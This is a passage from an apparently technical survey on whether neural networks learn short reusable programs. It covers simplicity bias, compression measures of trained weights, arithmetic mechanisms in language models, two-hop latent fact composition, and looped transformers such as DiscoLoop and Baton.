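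Like the experiments on random weights, the indirect evidence makes some kind of simplicity bias likely but doesn't single out short programs.

Furman calls the hypothesis unfinished and says the evidence does not establish a consistent bias towards simplicity. Modular addition may be unusually easy to read because the networks are shallow and heavily regularised. There is also no definition of a program for continuous weights. If someone gradually changes the weights of a network with a certain subroutine into those of a network without it, the behaviour changes smoothly and the subroutine disappears at no particular point. No one knows how gradient descent, which uses only local information, could search efficiently for programs when the known general methods take exponential time.

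### Do all weight settings have the same length?

A commenter named Artemy objected that a network with a fixed number of weights takes the same number of bits to write down whatever the weights are. A network of 1,000 weights at 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits, whether it has memorised a table or learned a rule. Training cannot favour shorter programs if every candidate has the same length, so Artemy suggested that the hypothesis is really about simple functions.

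Furman replied that between the weights and the function there is a level he calls the effective program. Programmable chips have a similar level, since every configuration file for a given chip has the same length, but some files set up tiny circuits and leave most of the chip idle. Networks can likewise have redundant weights or neurons that never fire. The effective program matters to training because two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further gradient steps.

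Information theory can quantify this idea. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the "bits-back" argument of Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, in which a sender transmits a network to a receiver. If many weight settings work equally well, the sender's choice among them can encode a second message. The bits that encode that message don't count towards the network's length. If 7,000 of the 8,000 bits encode the second message, the effective length is 1,000 bits. This resolves the objection about equal lengths, but it measures volume in weight space, which matches program length only under the assumptions that Bushnaq could not prove for networks.

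Other comments were about what training can find. Furman agreed that gradient descent cannot learn a good pseudorandom function in any reasonable time, since that would break modern cryptography, even though the function's program may be short enough to write into the weights. Another commenter, Mixa, recalled an experiment in which a network had to compute the parity of several simple yes-or-no judgements about images. Training stalled at about four judgements. When the network also received the correct answer to each judgement, it could handle about 20.

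A commenter trained in program synthesis thought the main claim was almost obvious, but expected networks to resemble programs produced by simulated evolution, modular in many ways but with a lot of odd dependencies, and simple but not as simple as possible. Artemy added that data augmentation and architecture affect generalisation, which suggests that a universal preference for short programs can't fully explain it.

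### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, without the special conditions of the modular-addition experiments. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components matter, they replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce it.

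Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a range of inputs or to a remainder. Each rule slightly raises the right answer's score, and several together can single it out. For example, 158 is the only number from 150 to 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to rules of this kind, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm.

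Deleting the neurons for one rule at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

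In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, the rules built up gradually, without a switch like the one in grokking. Deleting 25 rule neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage tested. The researchers acknowledge that people defined the rule categories, and that models reading numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### One algorithm or two descriptions of it?

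Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers below 100, GPT-J brings their helices to the last position, builds the helix of the sum in layers 14 to 18, and reads the answer from it in layers 19 to 27. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

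The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even results can be described either as a narrow rule or as a wave of period 2. The modular-addition networks find the answer by combining neurons that each respond to a group of candidates, and researchers readily call that an algorithm. Identifying the step that turns two helices into a third would settle the matter, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate it, and they allow that the clock method may be one of several that the models use together. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these sums right, so it is not using an exact procedure.

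Longer sums are more revealing, because the ordinary method works from right to left while a model writes its answer from left to right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that the three models it tested look only one digit ahead. In 345 + 258, the first digit of the answer is 5 or 6, depending on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. A model that looks only as far as the tens can't tell which digit to write, and the three models struggle with chains of carries like this.

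Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found a more uniform procedure in Qwen3-4B, which they tested on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry into each column as a continuous quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the digit total of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. If Φ is 0.98 and noise turns it into 1.02, the answer is off by one, which is the error the model typically makes. This would be one short rule for every column, carried out imprecisely, so errors alone do not imply a collection of special cases.

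Language models' comparisons of measurements give clearer evidence of shortcuts. The short algorithm for deciding whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m is to convert both lengths to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested several explanations of how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models choose. For pairs of lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The cues usually agree when one length is much greater, so the model can do well on most comparisons without converting units.

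A model may also switch between methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula for how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. The formula works for Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but fails for Gemini Pro, whose errors are erratic. When the prompt forced Pro to use a specified digit-by-digit procedure, the formula worked for it too. This suggests that Pro may normally use different algorithms for different lengths. In contrast, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for hours, days and months.

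Altogether, the evidence fits a prediction by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, that learned programs will often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". They also explain how a less accurate solution can win. With n examples, an idealised Bayesian learner favours the solution with the smaller value of

n × loss + λ ln n

where the loss is the average per example and λ is the learning coefficient, which is lower for solutions that tolerate more changes to the weights. Suppose a set of rough rules has a loss 0.01 higher than an exact algorithm, but a λ that is lower by 10. The rules win until the learner has seen about 9,100 examples. If gradient descent behaves similarly, a model may keep its shortcuts for any kind of problem that is rare in its training data.

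### Compressing trained weights

Researchers have also tried to measure the description length of trained networks without first working out what the networks do. The total size of the weights is a poor measure of description length. According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), even a small weight can store information in its later digits, and in principle a single weight could encode an entire collection of texts.

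Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of a network's weights. They typically round each weight to 8 bits and sort the bits into eight grids, with the first bit of every weight in one grid, the second in another, and so on. They cut each grid into blocks of at most 4 × 4 bits and look up the complexity of each distinct block in a table, which was made by simulating small Turing machines and counting how often each block appears in their output. Each distinct block adds its complexity to the total once, plus the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. The final score is this total as a percentage of the total for random weights.

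In networks that classify pictures of clothing, training on more images raised accuracy and lowered the score, to about 5% in the largest network. When another network began to overfit, its score rose. Across 100 trained image models, the reduction was mostly in the leading bits, while the last bits looked random. How well gzip, a common compression program, compressed the raw weights had no meaningful relationship with learning.

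Lower scores therefore went with better generalisation, but the amount of data changed along with both, so the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. In the grokking experiment, a network trained on arithmetic modulo 97 had a high score while it failed on unseen problems. The score fell once the error on those problems had reached zero and kept falling afterwards, so at least part of the compression came after generalisation and did not cause it. The score also varies greatly between set-ups. In one check, networks with 86% accuracy had weights that were still about 96% as complex as random ones.

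*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses a measure called prequential regret, which is based on how well a network predicts each batch of training data before learning from it. A network that learns quickly builds up little regret. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photograph collections, regret's correlation with generalisation error was above 0.9, so networks with a smaller upper limit tended to generalise better. However, the code behind this limit gives short descriptions to whatever weights the training method tends to produce, and those weights need not contain a short algorithm.

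*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) proves that a two-part code exists for neural networks whose extra length depends on the learning coefficient. It also compares the coefficient with how far practical methods can compress trained networks. This comparison relates compressibility to another measure of complexity, so it doesn't by itself test whether more compressible networks generalise better.

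None of these measurements can detect a function call. The tables that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues use capture patterns only within small blocks, so two copies of a function in different layers, with their neurons in a different order, would look like unrelated sets of weights. A network that stored the function once and used it twice could have weights that look exactly like those of a network that used it once.

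## Whether a standard transformer can use one stored function twice

Researchers can look for function calls without decoding a network's weights by asking it questions that need the same kind of lookup twice. "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" is a two-hop question. To answer it step by step, a network has to find Bob's mother, say Alice, and then find Alice's boss. Alice is the bridge entity, and her name does not appear in the question. A program could store one function f that takes a person and a relation and returns another person, and call it twice: f(f(Bob, mother), boss). A standard transformer runs each layer only once per forward pass, so it is not obvious how it could make the second call.

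### Reuse across positions but not across depth

In a forward pass, a function stored in one layer can run at every token position, as with the leap-year test, but the other layers have different weights.

Information in the grid moves only upwards and to the right. Attention in layer 11 can read what layer 10 produced at the same token or an earlier one, but layer 10 can't read its own output. Suppose layer 10 stores two facts, that Alice is Bob's mother and that Mary is Alice's boss. When the question is "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", layer 10 outputs Alice's name, which only later layers can use. Extra tokens don't help, because layer 10 gets its input from layer 9 in every column. The network therefore needs a copy of the fact about Alice's boss in a later layer. It still needs the early copy for questions that begin with that fact, such as "Who is Alice's boss's best friend?"

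The restriction no longer applies if the model writes down "Alice" before it answers. The name then enters the first layer as a new token, and the same layers can look up her boss.

### Three ways to store the answers

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compared three algorithms that a network might use. It could memorise the answer to every two-hop question separately, store every fact twice, or store every fact once and apply the same function twice. For N people and R relations, naming one person takes log2 N bits, so with 1,000 people each answer takes about 10 bits. With 17 relations, the totals are:

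| Algorithm | Formula | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | N × R² × log2 N | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Two copies of the facts | 2 × N × R × log2 N | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| One function used twice | N × R × log2 N | 169,000 | 85,000 |

The last column uses a 2024 finding by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that transformers can memorise up to about 2 bits of facts per parameter (roughly one weight). If that limit also holds for two-hop questions, the number of facts a network can learn should reveal which algorithm it uses.

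*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes two designs at opposite extremes, both possible in principle for a transformer. One follows a chain of k facts through k layers. The other stores the whole tree of possible answers in the vector representing the starting person. With 17 relations and two hops, that tree has 289 final answers per person.

### Measuring how much the networks stored

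Johnston and colleagues invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 randomly chosen relations to others and four properties, such as an employer. Because the relations were random, there were no patterns to exploit, such as a person's "child" having that person as a "parent". They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. Training typically lasted about 10 million steps, until the networks had almost stopped improving.

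They estimated what a network had stored by subtracting its remaining error, in bits, from the information in the dataset. For example, 17,000 relations among 1,000 people contain 169,000 bits. A network that gives every right answer a probability of 1/2 still lacks one bit per answer, so it has stored about 152,000 bits. Two-hop questions add a step to the estimate, because the final answer depends on two lookups. If the network gives the right final answer a probability of 0.49 and the lookups are equally reliable, each lookup has a probability of about 0.7 of being right.

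On single facts alone, the networks stored around 1.6 bits per parameter, though earlier runs with different settings came closer to 2. On two-hop questions, the assumption of two copies fitted the 2-bit limit far better than either alternative. The smallest networks did little better than guessing. As the networks got larger, their estimated content rose almost to the limit, then levelled off when they had few facts left to learn.

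This method can't fully separate the storage limit from the algorithm because it tests them together. A network that kept one copy of each fact but used its weights half as efficiently would look much the same as one that kept two copies. But the networks that wrote out the intermediate answer learned more facts than their weights could hold in two copies, and approached the number they could hold in one. The same kind of network can therefore use its weights efficiently when one copy of each fact is enough.

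### Leaving facts out of the two-hop questions

The algorithms also differ in which new questions they can answer. Johnston and colleagues removed from the training data all two-hop questions that contained a particular person, relation or fact in a particular position, but kept every fact as a single-fact question. For instance, a network might learn directly that Mary is Alice's boss, but no training question would use that fact for its second hop.

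| Missing from training | Table of all answers | Two copies | One function used twice | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the complete question | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeded |
| A fact in the position where the question needs it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Failed |

When models answered without written reasoning, every result matched the prediction for two copies. Learning a fact on its own did not make it available for either hop of a two-hop question.

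With written reasoning, networks always succeeded when the second fact had been missing from two-hop questions, but never when the first person had been. Results for the other omissions varied from run to run. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the networks had also learned which names tend to appear in which positions, and that this competed with the general rule. A network that stores its facts once can therefore still fail these tests, so the storage measurements are also needed to establish that the other networks had two copies.

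### Small networks that kept memorising

With a different dataset, some small networks never learned to combine facts. Each person had 4 relations instead of 17, but there were still ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question, so each two-hop question appeared 2.5 times as often as each single fact, compared with about 0.6 times in the main experiment. These networks memorised two-hop answers one by one, learned almost no single facts, and failed on every kind of new question.

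Johnston and colleagues think the networks were stuck in a local minimum. Memorising two-hop answers reduced the error fastest at first, and it filled the available weights. To combine single facts, a network would first have had to learn them, which meant losing answers it had memorised and increasing its error. The benefit of switching was also smaller than in the main experiment, because two copies of the single facts take half as many bits as a full table of two-hop answers when there are 4 relations, but less than an eighth as many when there are 17. Even so, combining facts would have fitted in the networks' weights and performed substantially better, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

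Johnston and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity directly, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. If a network looks up Alice before her boss, a probe might find "Alice" in its middle layers. But the probes recovered the bridge entity no better from networks that seemed to combine facts than from those that had memorised answers. The bridge entity was also barely easier to recover than someone connected to the first person by a relation the question didn't involve. The evidence for two copies in these networks is therefore indirect.

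### The circuit found in 2024

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had already located the two lookups. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-hop facts, keeping 5% of the single facts out of all two-hop training examples. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but took roughly 50 times as many steps to learn to answer new combinations of the other 95%. After 2 million steps, it still had not learned to combine the 5% it had seen only as single facts.

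Wang and colleagues traced the computation by replacing activations with those from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. They also checked which words the activations in the middle of the network made most likely. In the trained network, the layers up to layer 5 found the bridge entity, and layers 5 to 8 used it to find the answer. While the network was learning to generalise, the link from the bridge entity to the answer grew much stronger, which suggests that the upper layers were learning the second lookup.

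Memorisation requires the network to store about 314,000 facts, while storing the single facts twice requires at most 80,000. Weight decay should favour the smaller solution, and increasing it did make the network generalise sooner. But training doesn't reward the network for copying a fact into the upper layers if no training question needs it there. Together, these points explain the delayed success and the permanent failure.

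The same researchers trained networks to compare two entities, and these networks did generalise to facts that appeared in training only individually, not in comparisons. Neither lookup in a comparison depends on the other's result, so both can use the same early layers at different tokens. The failure occurs only when one lookup needs the result of another.

In both experiments, the networks were trained only to predict answers, whereas language models are trained to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tried both methods on an eight-layer transformer. With either method, the transformer's accuracy never exceeded 1.2% when the bridge entity had not served as a bridge in training.

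Longer chains should need more copies of the stored function. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, tested questions with two to four hops and found that the number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data it needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier questions reduced the amount of data needed.

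### Facts in the right layers are not enough

If the only problem were a missing copy in the late layers, putting each fact in the right layer should fix it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried this with Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained the model on invented pairs of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each fact in a separate document. The model learned the facts and could combine them when it wrote out its reasoning, but otherwise it did no better than chance on new two-hop questions.

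They reasoned that layer order alone could not explain such a complete failure. If each fact ended up in a random layer, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be around 50%. They then trained only the lower layers on the facts needed first and only layers 12 to 24 on the facts needed second, before training all layers on two-hop examples. Accuracy on new questions stayed near chance. The test was imperfect because the staged training also weakened the model's recall of single facts, but it is strong evidence that storing the facts in the right layers is not enough.

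Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents the bridge entity in the wrong form for the second lookup. When the model learns where Hay was born, the name "Hay" is in the text. In a two-hop question, Hay is the result of the first lookup, which the model represents in a form suited to producing the word "Hay". A Python function can take its own output as input when both have the same type, but training a network on separate facts does not make its outputs usable as inputs in this way.

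*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) explains what the upper layers learn instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the 2024 set-up and tested every combination of facts that had and had not appeared in two-hop training questions. For the first hop, the network could eventually use a fact it had seen only on its own, but for the second it never could. Johnston and colleagues' networks failed in both positions, so the two experiments agree only about the second hop.

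When a network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5. The upper layers only pass it on, and Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict almost exactly what these layers did. In two-hop questions, the upper layers have to combine the bridge entity with a relation and look up a second fact, which training on single facts never teaches them to do.

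The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, using the network's internal representations as inputs instead of words. Accuracy improved substantially, although this extra training included no two-hop questions. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers, which makes the network a looped one, also worked. The researchers describe the original problem as a mismatch between layers, not missing knowledge. But their remedy trains the upper layers on each fact in a form they can use, which amounts to storing the second copy there.

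### When the second lookup already works

Missing copies can't explain every failure. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied language models that already knew the second fact needed to answer a question. For example, a model that knows Japan's head of state may learn through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) that a person is now a citizen of Japan. It can repeat the new fact, but often can't name the head of state of her country. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 30% of 213 such questions, compared with 54% for the same questions with their original facts.

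Shi then replaced the model's representation of "her country" with the one it forms when it reads the word "Japan". Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how the model had learned the new fact. Substituting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup already worked but had received the wrong input. When Shi trained the model to represent the new country as it does when reading the country's name, accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 71%.

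Depth mattered too. In the unedited model, supplying the bridge entity worked in the early to middle layers but failed in the late ones, where the second lookup had already started. A chain of lookups therefore needs a copy of the second fact in a late enough layer, and the bridge entity in a form that copy can use. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes an editing method that tries to meet the first requirement by writing the same fact into many layers from the 5th to the 20th, so that any of the copies can be used in a chain.

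### Answers without a second lookup

A network can answer a two-hop question correctly without performing two lookups. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a small addition to the training data lets standard transformers combine facts they have seen only separately. The added examples, called identity bridges, map an entity to itself.

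*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that training with such examples makes two-hop answers possible and that training without them fails. The examples cause the network to represent Bob much as it represents Alice, so what it has learned about Alice also applies to Bob. The network then finds the answer with one lookup, using an input that stands for both people.

This shortcut removes the need for a second copy, but only in limited settings. The earlier experiments used only one relation for the second hop and at most nine for the first. More second-hop relations make the shortcut harder to use, because a single representation of Bob can't easily resemble his mother, his boss and his best friend all at once. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested identity bridges with many more second-hop relations and no two-hop training examples, and found zero accuracy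 on new questions.

Pretrained models may also find answers out of order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) copied activations from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into a separate prompt to see which entities the models could name from them. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected from a chain of lookups. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity, which became readable at layer 5.6.

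Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts early and select among them later. An early trace of the answer could come from a direct association with words in the question. A trace can be readable without the model using it, but their interventions suggest that these early traces do influence the answer, especially in the weaker model and on longer chains. Success on familiar facts is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the chain.

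### Frontier models in 2026

Larger models have become much better at two-hop questions. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026) tested models that had to answer immediately. The questions combined facts that rarely appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

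| Model | Two-hop accuracy | Three-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are the least certain, because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged it and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone undetected.

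The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 include a boost from filler text. When a count from 1 to 300 followed the question, Gemini's two-hop accuracy rose from 46% to 60% and its three-hop accuracy from 18% to 34%. Filler adds tokens but no layers, so it can't give the model more lookups in sequence. It may instead let the model search for each fact at several tokens at once.

In Greenblatt's other tests, models did much worse when one lookup depended on another. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, with 89% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled a similar sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%. The recalled numbers don't depend on each other, so a model can find them in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

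These successes show that standard transformers can combine stored facts. The models may still rely on two copies of a fact, because their trillions of words of training text contain many facts in both positions and they have room to store them more than once. No one has measured storage in these models as Johnston and colleagues did in small ones, so the number of copies is unknown.

### Facts in the prompt

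Models follow chains of facts much better when the prompt states the facts than when they must recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with reasoning switched off. It built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used only those in which the model could recall every fact. From memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains, all three correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions.

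The architecture may explain this gap. The residual stream carries the text of the prompt through every layer, so a late layer can read a fact from the prompt as easily as an early layer can. The network still has to match a name to a statement twice, at two different depths, but the same matching operation works for any fact. A second copy of that operation takes far fewer parameters than a second copy of all the facts stored in the model.

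But models don't acquire this second matching step automatically. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens and gave them a simple test. The prompt gave three people's birth years. It then paired each of three more people with someone in the first group born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time, and nearly all the models scored within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

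All the models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the birth year directly, so the extra hop caused the difficulty. These models had only been pretrained, unlike most models people use. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training, before a model has learned most of its knowledge.

Even strong models can follow only a limited number of steps. When the facts were in the prompt, Kimi answered 99% of three-hop questions, 81% of four-hop, 58% of five-hop and 29% of six-hop questions. A standard transformer has to fit every successive lookup into a fixed number of layers, whereas a program with a loop would follow six links with the same code it uses for three.

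## Whether loops and written steps let a network reuse a function

A looped transformer sends the text through the same layers more than once. If h stands for the residual streams at all token positions and f for the block of shared layers, each pass computes

new h = f(old h)

so every fact stored in the block is available on every pass.

Many experiments shorten "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" to the three tokens "Bob", "mother" and "boss". On the first pass, attention brings "Bob" to the position of "mother", where the MLPs look up the pair and add a representation of Alice to the residual stream. The network can't yet produce the answer at the position of "boss", because some of the layers that store facts have already run by the time Alice is available. On the second pass, attention carries Alice to the position of "boss", and the same MLPs look up her boss, Mary. The network therefore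 needs only one copy of the fact that Alice's boss is Mary, whether a question uses it as the first step or the second.

A network needs more than shared layers to call the same function twice successfully. The lookup has to return Alice in a form that it also accepts as input, because the second pass starts from what the first pass left in the stream. The network also needs a rule for when to stop, because another pass could replace Mary with something else. In Musat's theorem about looped networks and short programs, a dedicated neuron signals when to stop, but for trained networks an engineer often chooses the number of passes.

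### More passes for longer chains

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers two tests. One repeated the set-up of Wang and colleagues, in which 5% of the single facts never appeared in a two-hop training question. A four-layer block that ran once failed completely on questions that combined these facts. Running the block twice let the network learn to answer them, and running it four times cut the training needed from about 7,000 epochs (full passes through the data) to 2,000. A standard eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as running the four-layer block twice, never answered any of these questions.

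The eight-layer network found the bridge entity from an unpractised fact, but only from layer 7 onwards, too late for a second lookup. In the looped network, the bridge entity from the first pass was available to all four layers in the second pass. To test whether this mattered, Kohli and colleagues corrupted the first half of the question, then restored the original activation at the position of the first relation. Restoring it in any layer of the first pass helped recover the answer.

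The other test used longer chains than any in training. The researchers trained the networks on two-hop questions first, then raised the maximum by one hop each time the networks reached 95% accuracy on new questions. Trained with eight passes, the four-layer block learned chains of up to 16 hops. With extra passes but no further training, it could follow chains of up to 24 hops. The same change took a network trained with six passes from 13 hops to 17. Extra passes helped only networks trained with more than four. Standard transformers with up to 24 layers did not generalise to longer chains.

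These results are strong evidence of reuse, but they don't show exactly one lookup per pass. Sixteen hops in eight passes averages two per pass, so the four layers may hold two copies of some facts, or the network may process different parts of a chain at once. In an earlier version of the test, networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to follow chains of 80, but they were using only the last few relations. This worked because different starting points in randomly generated data can soon lead to the same entity. If almost everyone's boss's boss's boss is Mary, a network can answer without using the chain's starting point. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every relation a permutation, in which no two entities share an answer.

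A network that runs too many passes can lose the right answer, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer grows, peaks, and then shrinks as the loop continues. The peak is lower for longer chains, so their answers are easier to lose. Overthinking was milder in networks trained with a random number of passes between two and eight. Feeding the original question back in on every pass, a remedy from earlier work, did not solve the problem.

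A stopping rule can limit both the damage and the cost. Let p_t be the network's probabilities for the possible answers after pass t. The loop ends when

KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) < 0.01 and H(p_t) < 3

where KL measures how much the probabilities changed since the previous pass, and H is their entropy, which is high when the network is undecided. A rule that checked only for change often stopped too early, because the probabilities can hold steady while the network is still undecided. With both checks, the number of passes grew with the length of the chain, much as a program's loop runs longer on a longer list.

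### A correct result in the wrong form

Looping alone does not ensure that a result from one pass works as an input to the next. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two separate groups of 500 invented entities that shared the same 50 relations. A looped transformer learned all the single facts about both groups, but its two-hop training questions involved only group A. The researchers ran the looped block twice and also checked what the network would have answered after one pass.

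| Questions | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts, both groups | 100% | 100% |
| Two-hop questions from training, group A | 8.8% | 100% |
| New two-hop questions, group A | 0.9% | 71.1% |
| New two-hop questions, group B | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The network could give few of the training answers before the second pass, so it had not simply memorised them in one pass. After the first pass, it also identified the bridge entity, giving the right one a probability of almost exactly 1 for both groups. But the vector that represented the entity pointed in a different direction from the embedding of the entity's token that enters the first layer. The similarity between the two was 0.33 for group A and 0.27 for group B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The block had learned its facts from token embeddings, but in the second pass it had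 to look them up from this different vector.

Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining the network. Between the two passes, they changed the vector at the bridge position to

(1 − α) × old vector + α × embedding of the predicted entity

With α = 0.1, accuracy on group B rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy was close to 100% for both groups. The network therefore already had the facts and the procedure for the second lookup, but the input reached that lookup in a form it handled badly.

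DiscoLoop builds a similar correction into the network. After a pass, it weights every token's embedding by the probability the network gives that token, and adds the normalised sum to the stream. If the network gives Alice a probability close to 1, the sum is almost exactly Alice's embedding. With this change, networks reached near-perfect accuracy on both groups. When the facts were in simple English sentences, DiscoLoop scored about 95% on group B.

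The plain looped networks of Kohli and colleagues did well without such a correction, probably because their training data contained more two-hop questions per fact. It had about 6.8 for each fact, compared with two for each group A fact in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. Kohli and colleagues also held out individual facts rather than whole entities, so nearly every entity still served as a bridge in some training question. No entity in Fu and colleagues' group B did, and nothing in training encouraged the network to represent these entities in a form that the second pass could use.

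### Passing on a token embedding

Zhang and Chen could not reproduce DiscoLoop's result. In 32 runs with various settings, the network almost never answered questions about group B correctly. They traced the failure to the position that gives the final answer. DiscoLoop adds the network's prediction back into the stream at every position, including that one, so the network memorised the training answers in the first pass and copied them in the second. When Zhang and Chen stopped adding the prediction at the answer position but kept adding it everywhere else, two runs reached 97% and 100% accuracy on group B. They don't know which unreported setting allowed the original networks to avoid copying.

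Their own design, Baton, gives each position a separate slot for the result. The slot starts with the embedding of the input token. After the first pass, the network replaces it with the embedding of a predicted token, using the same kind of weighted sum as DiscoLoop. Later positions can read the slot on the second pass, but a position can't read its own, so the answer position can't directly copy its first guess.

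The three versions of Baton differ in where the prediction comes from. Baton-H takes it from the ordinary stream. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ add a side stream that training never requires to predict the next word. This side stream starts out processing "Bob's mother" as though the next word were "is", the word that comes just before the name in a single-fact sentence. The table gives accuracy on two-hop questions about group B, averaged over four or six runs.

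| Version | Trained on answers only: peak | Trained on answers only: end | Trained on every token: peak | Trained on every token: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | At least 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Baton-H fails when it trains on every token because one part of the network has to make two incompatible predictions. After the words "Bob's mother's", the ordinary stream has to predict the next word, "boss", but the slot only works if it predicts "Alice". When Zhang and Chen stopped requiring the prediction of "boss", average accuracy peaked at 93% but later fell to 6%.

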